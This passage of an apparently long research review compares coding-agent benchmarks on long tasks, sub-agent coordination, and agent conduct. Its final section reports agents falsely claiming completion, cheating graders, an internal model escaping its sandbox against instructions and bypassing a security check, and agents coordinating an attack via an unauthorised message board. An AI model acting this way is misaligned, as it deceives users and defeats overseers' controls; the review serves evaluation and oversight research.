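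This looks promising for long jobs, where redoing everything wastes the most work. But the trial-release runs lasted about a minute, and the fault was easy to trace to one setting. After several hours, an agent might have to work out which of hundreds of edits depended on the old schema. Even in these short tasks, agents misjudged the relevance of a notification in 5% of trials.

Another way to avoid needless retries is to check whether the change matters. If someone corrects a typo in the schema's comments, its version number changes, but a migration based on the old version will still work. Zheng and colleagues tested 1,600 harmless changes, and the version check blocked the agent's action after 80% of them. A check of specific conditions, which for the migration might be "the database is still PostgreSQL", blocked none. It also stopped every unsafe action the conditions covered, but missed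 all five additional hazards they didn't. These were scripted operations with gaps of less than a second. Listing in advance everything the work depends on would be much harder on a loosely specified job.

### Records that outlast the conversation

On a long job, the harness may shorten an agent's conversation, and one agent may finish before another needs its findings. Some systems therefore keep information in shared records that last for the whole project.

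*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AiScientist, a team of agents that can work on a machine-learning project for up to 24 hours. The agents share their findings through files. They can add to experiment logs but can't change earlier entries, and they can overwrite short-lived notes. Plans and reports have a current version and a history of earlier ones. A new agent gets a short index of these files and opens the ones it needs, so it doesn't have to rely on another agent's summary.

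Without the shared files, AiScientist scored 6.41 points lower on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. Its medal rate in the machine-learning competitions of MLE-Bench Lite fell by 31.82 percentage points. Most of the decline came in later rounds of improvement, when the agents needed to build on earlier results. This is good evidence that lasting records help, but the comparison removed the file system altogether, so it doesn't show how often agents relied on an outdated record. The logs should at least make changes easier to notice, since they keep old results alongside new ones.

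An agent gets no notice when a shared file changes, so it has to keep checking. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board that removes the need to check. An agent waiting for a new schema can watch the task that will produce it, write a note about how to continue, and stop running. When the task changes, the system wakes the agent, which can read the latest information before continuing.

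Hunt and colleagues work for Corvic, which makes the board, and their evidence comes from three small simulations and 16 real delegated tasks. An agent waiting for a wake-up used the same resources however long it waited, whereas the resources used by repeated checking grew about 165-fold. But the system missed 3.6% of the wake-ups, which could leave an agent waiting for something that had already happened. The notes could replace the full history only when they listed the facts the agent needed.

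Three of the 16 real tasks failed, and the board recorded all three as done. A version check would have accepted work from an agent that relied on one of those entries, because the agent would have read the latest version of the record.

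## Does splitting work among agents help on long tasks as it does on short ones?

A team might accept conflicts and stale reads if several agents got more done than one. Many coding tools now let an agent start sub-agents, each of which does part of its work. A typical fix in SWE-bench Verified changes about a dozen lines, so there is little to divide. A job that requires thousands of lines has more parts, so sub-agents might help there even if they don't help with a small bug.

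### Three coding agents, with and without sub-agents

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three coding tools with and without sub-agents: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (running Kimi K3). (This is a different team from the one behind Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.) Each tool attempted 354 tasks both ways, for a total of 2,124 runs, and its model, instructions and time limit stayed the same. When sub-agents were available, the main agent decided how many to start, if any, and what each should do.

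The short tasks were 100 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The long ones came from four other benchmarks. In RepoZero, the agent rewrites existing software in another programming language. In NL2Repo, it builds a project starting with only a written specification and an empty folder. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a finished program that it can run but whose code it can't see. In LoopsBench, it works through many connected pieces of a large project.

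The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved completely, first without sub-agents and then with them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
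| ProgramBench | 50 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

Sub-agents didn't raise any of the three agents' scores on the short tasks, and they made two much worse. The results on long tasks are mixed. Sub-agents raised Claude Code's score by 14 points on LoopsBench but lowered it by 16 on RepoZero, and Kimi Code did worse with them on NL2Repo. On SWE-bench Verified, they lowered Claude Code's score by 24 points, so a team that used that benchmark to decide whether to switch them on would reach the opposite conclusion from a team that used LoopsBench.

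SWE-bench scores also didn't predict which agent would do best on LoopsBench. Without sub-agents, Claude Code had the highest score on the short SWE-bench tasks, but it came last on LoopsBench with and without sub-agents, although with them it finished only one task behind the other two agents.

### Is the gain on LoopsBench real?

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 112 tasks taken from university programming projects, sequences of pull requests, and series of research papers that build on one another. Each task consists of smaller units with their own tests. Some units depend on earlier ones, and the tests for finished units keep running to check whether later work has broken something. The average reference solution has about 37,000 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

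The study of sub-agents used a random sample of 28 of these tasks. Claude Code solved two (7.1%) without sub-agents and six (21.4%) with them, including the original two. If sub-agents made no difference, each of the four additional tasks would have been equally likely to be solved only with them or only without them. All four would then have had the same outcome one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%), which is too often to rule out luck.

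The evidence that sub-agents hurt performance on short tasks is much stronger. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 5 tasks only with sub-agents and 29 only without them. By the same calculation, if sub-agents made no difference, a result at least this uneven would occur about once in 26,000 comparisons.

Li and colleagues report significance tests only for all 354 tasks together, not for LoopsBench alone. With sub-agents, Claude Code solved 42 fewer tasks and Kimi Code 19 fewer, both significant declines. Codex solved eight more, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

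They also ran each combination of agent, task and setting only once. As evidence that chance matters little, they point out that Codex's score on LoopsBench without sub-agents was close to its score in the original LoopsBench study. But Claude Code's score was much lower than in that study, where it solved 17.0% of the 112 tasks with the older Claude Opus 4.7, and 25.0% when an outer loop had it continue after its first stretch of work. With the newer Opus 5 and no sub-agents, it solved only 7.1%.

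An agent that solves 17% of tasks on average would solve two or fewer out of 28 about one time in eight. Part of Claude Code's gain may therefore come from an unusually low score without sub-agents. Different time limits could also explain the low score. So could different tools, because the original study may have let Claude Code start sub-agents.

The share of tests passed offers slightly better support for a benefit on long tasks. LoopsBench was the only benchmark on which sub-agents raised this share for all three agents, by 2.9 to 6.0 points. Averaged over the agents, sub-agents changed the share by −8.3 points on RepoZero, almost nothing on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. These changes rise with the average size of the programs in each benchmark.

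Li and colleagues conclude that splitting work among agents helps more on larger programs. The pattern fits this, but Claude Code alone accounts for nearly all of the loss on RepoZero, and Codex alone accounts for all of the gain on ProgramBench. The four benchmarks also differ in many ways besides program size.

### Tokens, time and the number of sub-agents

With sub-agents available, Codex used 3.31 times as many tokens across all tasks, Kimi Code about 2.4 times as many, and Claude Code 1.41 times as many. Only Codex solved more tasks overall with sub-agents than without them, and its token use per solved task still rose from 7.7 million to 24.1 million.

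The runs with sub-agents used more tokens, so a gain might come from doing more work rather than from dividing it among agents. In the original LoopsBench study, having Claude Code continue for longer raised its score by eight points, so a team could use the extra tokens that way instead.

Sub-agents rarely saved time. The average run took longer with them in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Code averaged 27.8 minutes with sub-agents and 17.5 without. In the 366 cases where an agent solved the same task both with and without sub-agents, it was faster with them 28% of the time and at least 20% faster 13% of the time.

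The average number of sub-agents rose from about seven on easy tasks to 16 on hard ones, mostly because of LoopsBench. On its hard tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 sub-agents, with about 25 running at the busiest point. Kimi Code started an average of 67, with about 37 running at the busiest point. Codex rarely had more than three running at once, and in about a quarter of its runs it started sub-agents but never ran two at the same time.

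### Rebuilding seqtk

An agent can divide a job sensibly and still fail, as Kimi Code did in one ProgramBench run. It had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences such as DNA.

The main agent first tried out the original program. It then wrote the code that all the commands would share, such as the code for reading sequence files. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds. Each sub-agent had its own files to write and could compare its results with the original program's.

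The main agent then waited for the whole batch to finish. It assumed the sub-agents had two hours, although only 22.5 minutes remained. Two of them reported finishing, after 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the main agent did nothing with their work. The deadline stopped the other 18, five of which had already saved code without reporting back.

No agent had put the parts together or tested the whole program. The program built and passed 92 of 440 tests, but it rejected the command `seq` as unrecognised because the sub-agent responsible for `seq` had never written it. If the main agent had looked in the shared folder after half an hour, it could have tested what was there and perhaps written `seq` itself.

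Kimi Code passed 21% of the tests on this task, one of its better results. Its average across all ProgramBench tasks was 1.7% with sub-agents and 1.5% without them. Its runs lasted about 40 minutes on average in both settings, so it probably ran out of time on almost every task. Codex finished in about 25 minutes on average and passed more than half of the tests.

A time limit may also explain some of Claude Code's losses. With sub-agents, its runs averaged about 39 minutes on RepoZero, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. If the limit was 40 minutes on all three, most of these runs must have ended at or near it. Without sub-agents, its RepoZero runs averaged 29 minutes, which left more time to finish. On LoopsBench, its runs with sub-agents averaged an hour and a half, so the limit there was longer. A team that can allow longer runs might lose less from using sub-agents than the RepoZero results suggest.

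### How coordination goes wrong

Li and colleagues reviewed all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and found 804 coordination problems across 650 of them.

| Kind of problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting changes to shared files or settings | 33.2% | A sub-agent replaces a file that the main agent has already finished |
| Poor supervision | 29.0% | A sub-agent fails and the main agent doesn't take over its work |
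| Poor division of the work | 28.5% | Seventeen sub-agents study a program and none of them starts rebuilding it |
| Missing or lost information | 9.3% | One sub-agent's code returns a number, while another's tests expect text |

Of the 28 specific problems identified, the most common, at 19% of the total, was starting so many sub-agents that too little time or computing budget remained for essential work. Another 16% were sub-agents that stopped before they had finished. Longer limits would probably have prevented some of these problems, but perhaps not all, because an agent with more time might also start more sub-agents.

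Codex and Claude Code tended to fail in different ways. Conflicting edits made up 63% of Codex's problems. Its main agent often kept writing code while sub-agents changed the same files. Claude Code's most common problem, at 40%, was dividing work unevenly, usually with too many sub-agents investigating and too little time left to build anything.

A coordination problem doesn't always make a task fail. In one RepoZero run, a Codex sub-agent overwrote the main agent's program with a differently organised version. The main agent reconciled the two versions and passed the official test. The conflict took extra time and tokens but didn't affect the score.

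### Which jobs can agents divide?

The length of a job alone doesn't determine whether sub-agents will help, as the hundred renames and the database migration from earlier show. Suppose each rename takes a minute. One agent needs 100 minutes. Ten agents need ten minutes, plus perhaps five to hand out the work and ten to combine it, so they finish in 25. Now suppose each of the migration's four stages takes half an hour. Four agents still need two hours, plus time for each handover, because each has to wait for the one before.

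A job takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent stages, however many agents share it. LoopsBench tasks average about 47 units, and the longest chain in a typical task has six. If the units were spread evenly along that chain, about eight could proceed at once, which would leave plenty of room for parallel work even though Li, Fang and colleagues designed the benchmark around dependence between units.

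Splitting work among agents helps less when they share files. Two agents can write two independent commands for seqtk at the same time, but both may need to change the file that lists the available commands. The number of pairs that might conflict also grows faster than the number of agents. Four agents form six pairs, and 20 form 190. Locks can prevent such conflicts, but they cancelled out most of the benefit of having more agents in Cursor's long runs, which had no control group.

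Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, they reported to a lead agent, discussed the task with each other, or did both. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so it couldn't score higher just by doing more.

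| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while another read a company's filings and a third assessed the effect on its business. A lead agent then combined their findings. A typical PlanCraft task has only a few steps, which have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another the list of materials and a third the crafting, although the third could have done everything.

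Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified. The single agent scored 52.2% and the best team 51.1%, but each model attempted only 20 tasks with each kind of team, or 160 runs across the eight models, so the gap amounts to fewer than two runs. The best team may have been no worse than one agent, but these results don't suggest that dividing short repairs among agents helps.

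Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The results for Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code partly fit this rule. Excluding ProgramBench, where every score was zero, eight of 12 scores moved in the predicted direction, two stayed the same and two moved the other way. Chance would produce some of this agreement, because a score that is low partly through bad luck tends to be higher on the next attempt.

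The 45% rule also doesn't distinguish between two reasons for a low score. An agent may fail because the job has too many parts for the time available, in which case more agents could help. But it may also fail because one part is too hard, and 20 copies of the same model may all fail at that part.

### Two agents and two features

If each agent works on a separate copy of the code, no agent can overwrite another's work, but the copies have to be merged at the end. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents work this way, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent gets one feature to add, based on a pull request of fewer than 200 lines. The agents can't see each other's instructions or code, but they can exchange messages. When both have finished, a program merges their work and runs the tests for both features.

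In one example, the first agent makes images editable and the second adds a backup function, and both have to change the code that saves an image. The researchers checked that the features in each task were compatible, so a good solution always existed.

When two agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 split the work of adding two features, they succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. The average drop across all five models was smaller, at 30%, partly because the weakest model did badly even when it worked alone.

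Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to each other, which made conflicting edits less common but didn't significantly improve the success rate. Merge conflicts occurred 29% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first message, and 52% of the time otherwise. But the agents' agreements were mostly about who would edit which lines. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use, and the code merged successfully but failed the tests.

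The researchers also examined 50 failures in detail. The most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent ignored what its partner had told it. In one case, an agent announced exactly where it would insert a new variable, and its partner went on as if that code wouldn't exist. In 32% of the failures, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because it had no access to that agent's copy of the code.

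In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent meant an extra feature to complete, some of this decline was inevitable. A 68.6% chance of completing two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination probably also became harder. These tasks seem to have been much easier than the rest of the benchmark, where two agents rarely reached a 25% success rate.

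CooperBench makes teamwork harder than it needs to be. Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to conflict, and no agent could inspect and repair the combined code, whereas the main agent in Claude Code or Codex can. Even so, its tasks are small, so the length of the work can't explain the drop in success. Two agents can interfere with each other even on a change that one of them could make alone.

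### What each agent needs to know

One argument for using sub-agents on long tasks is that each starts with a short, relevant history. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, examined 193 single-agent runs on 45 command-line tasks. As a run went on, the share of earlier steps the agent needed for its current step fell from 33% to 14%. A sub-agent that only has to write one seqtk command, for example, doesn't need the record of how the main agent wrote the file reader.

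They then gave the same 45 tasks to six kinds of team, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the kind of team, steps that didn't advance the task were two to five times as common as with one agent, mostly because agents repeated things that had already been tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. New agents also lacked background, and their commands failed up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as in later ones.

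Another model, GPT-5.5, made these judgements about relevance and progress, and Shen and colleagues use them to argue for their own method of organising agents. The results still point to a trade-off. A short history contains less irrelevant material, but it may also leave out something the agent needs, such as a record that another agent has already tried the same repair.

Sub-agents can also do more than save time. Li and colleagues studied 131 pairs of runs in which the version with sub-agents got a better result or finished sooner. In one, eight sub-agents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm, which cut the time from about 12 minutes to eight. In another, the main agent and a sub-agent each rebuilt the same game program, and the main agent combined the best parts. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, whereas the agent working alone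 produced a program that didn't build. Sometimes a sub-agent found a mistake in the main agent's work early enough to fix it. The researchers chose these runs because they had gone well, so they don't show how often sub-agents help.

In *MA-Mesh*, by Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), a lead agent divides a task and decides whether the agents on each part should work in sequence, work in parallel and merge their results, debate, or repeatedly improve one answer. The lead agent chose parallel work only 23% of the time. MA-Mesh took an average of 4.5 minutes per task, compared with 8.3 and 16.3 minutes for two other multi-agent systems, and cost slightly less than they did. The systems differ in many other ways, so the choice of structure may not explain the time saved.

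MA-Mesh also replaces any agent that doesn't respond within a set time. When Lee and colleagues deliberately shut down agents at random during tasks to build programs with graphical interfaces, MA-Mesh's success rate fell from 75.3% to 71.1%, while that of the best other system fell from 72.8% to 48.0%. All the systems used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. A similar time limit might have saved the seqtk run if the main agent had set it to the remaining 22 minutes instead of two hours.

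## Do short coding tests show how an agent will conduct itself in a long run?

An agent that fails a task may say so, or it may report that everything works. Both count as failures in a pass rate, which also doesn't show whether an agent that passed followed its instructions or cheated. Someone who leaves an agent alone for a day may care about this conduct as much as about the success rate.

An agent's conduct matters less on a small repair because a person can read a dozen changed lines in a few minutes. With thousands of lines, the user may have to rely on the tests and the agent's own report. A long run also gives an agent more chances to do something it shouldn't. Desai and colleagues give a median of 187 steps per run for SWE-bench and 2,347 for SWE-Marathon. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, it would break at least one in about 2% of 187-step runs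 and 21% of 2,347-step runs.

### False reports of completion

Zeng and colleagues examined how agents ended the steps they failed in Multi-step SWE. Agents rarely ran out of time on these steps, only 12% of which came within five minutes of the limit.

To find out why the agents stopped, the researchers sampled 2,157 steps, including at least 140 failed and 91 passed steps for each of the nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the agent's last messages into four groups without being told which model had written them or whether the step had passed. The researchers then weighted the results to match each model's actual numbers of passes and failures.

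| What the agent reported after a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| The step is complete, with no problem mentioned | 52% |
| A specific check fails or a feature is missing | 26% |
| It stopped because of the time limit | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no problem, the step had still failed 57% of the time. The failure rate across all steps was 65%, so users learned very little from such a report. Reliability varied by model, with Claude Opus 5.5 wrong in 26% of these reports and Grok 4.7 in 82%.

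An agent may give a false report without meaning to deceive. Claude Fable 5.1 built a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but got the sizes of floats wrong. Floats are elements that text wraps around. Only two public tests covered them, compared with 22 hidden tests, and the agent had no failing test to report. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted this because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. The four groups don't separate agents that missed a fault from those that saw it and didn't report it.

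The labels may also be biased towards Claude models, because Claude Opus 5.5 assigned them and may have recognised admissions more easily in wording like its own. The two Claude models mentioned gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A second round of labelling agreed with the first 94.5% of the time, which shows that the labels were consistent but doesn't show that a person would have chosen the same ones.

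A short benchmark can hide an agent's habit of claiming success whether or not it succeeded. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified. An agent with that score could report success on every task and be wrong only 3% of the time. If it also reported success on every task in Multi-step SWE, and failed as often as the average agent there, 65% of its reports would be false.

### Cheating and the time horizon

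In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

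| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

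METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest SWE-bench Verified score of the eight models compared earlier, at 96.2%. Nobody could have inferred the problem METR ran into from that score. This doesn't mean the model cheated on SWE-bench, but the score wouldn't show it if it had.

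A pass rate can hide cheating even when the grader catches every attempt. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help review all 1,300 runs in SWE-Marathon. Agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of runs, and in 132 runs (10.2%) they submitted work containing a deliberate attempt to get around the grader. None of the 132 passed, so the pass rate counts them the same as honest failures. The real number may be higher, because the review could find only cheating that left traces.

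GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The harness seems to matter too. Among the failed runs that researchers classified by cause, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. METR likewise warns that a harness's instructions and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. A company therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one harness will apply in its own.

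### What OpenAI found when its staff used a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

One incident happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The agent followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on submitting when they hit the same barrier.

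The model had also found a real improvement to the training method, so a grader that checked only the training result would have recorded a success. The persistence that makes a model good at difficult work also helped this one do something OpenAI had told it not to do.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been working on. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it deliberately worked around the check. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time isn't enough, because each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result the user would never have approved.

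OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

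This is a company's account of its own model, and it gives no rates. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so part of the apparent improvement could be chance. OpenAI later restored limited access and says it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

Misconduct can also involve many agents at once. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents in a July 2026 test used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. A test of single agents could not have revealed such coordination.

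### Are conduct and SWE-bench scores unrelated?

These cases all come from long or difficult work. Without the same measurements on short tasks, we can't tell whether the models that lead on SWE-bench behave better or worse than the rest. The cases do show that conduct needs to be measured separately.

Some evidence links scores on short coding tests to conduct in long runs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests of each feature on its own, and hidden tests then checked the features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. When the researchers divided the models into two groups by SWE-bench score, the higher-scoring group produced more programs that really worked.

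The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with program size. Among the worst results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which usually means getting a high score without doing the intended work. But most of the gap came from features that worked separately but failed when combined, so it mainly measures poor work that the visible tests didn't catch.

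Deliberate cheating was rare. In the clearest case, Codex wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored answers for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the run, but it passed only 53% of the visible tests, so the software that chose between versions kept the lookup version.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) separates ability from conduct more clearly. Thirteen models did tasks such as finding errors in a server's logs. Every task had an honest solution, but the agent could also take shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file it wasn't meant to use. Thaman recorded success and cheating separately, and ran harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available.

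| Model | Success rate | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often, but o3 cheated much more. A buyer who chose by success rate alone would have had no reason to avoid it. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between success and cheating is only 0.06, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

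Cheating on the standard tasks was a much better guide to cheating on the harder ones, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The two versions were very similar, which makes the close agreement less surprising. Still, a short test that records cheating may identify the models most likely to cheat on harder work. It can't establish that a model will never cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat on the standard tasks, but both did on the harder ones.

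Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. Length may not explain the jump, because the fifth task was also the first whose result the agent couldn't check. The samples were also small. Each model did five chains of each length, for a total of 65 per length, so the average cheating rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five chains. The models are also fairly old, and each task had a 15-minute limit.

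Difficulty may matter more than length. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models played three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty and could cheat at all of them. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the games got harder. In one game, Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word, and the researchers made it harder by allowing fewer guesses, which also made it shorter. If difficulty is the main cause, a hard ten-minute task could reveal more about an agent's conduct than an easy ten-hour one.

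An agent's conduct also depends on its environment. When Thaman restricted the agents' access to files and made the checks stricter, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed. A team can therefore reduce some kinds of misconduct without changing the model.

No published study appears to measure the same conduct in the same models on both SWE-bench and runs that last for hours. Researchers could do this by giving agents short and long tasks of similar difficulty, with the same model, harness and instructions, and recording how often they make false reports, violate instructions or cheat. A low rate of misconduct would not necessarily be reassuring. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might become more concerned if later models showed much less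 misconduct, since they could have learned to avoid detection.
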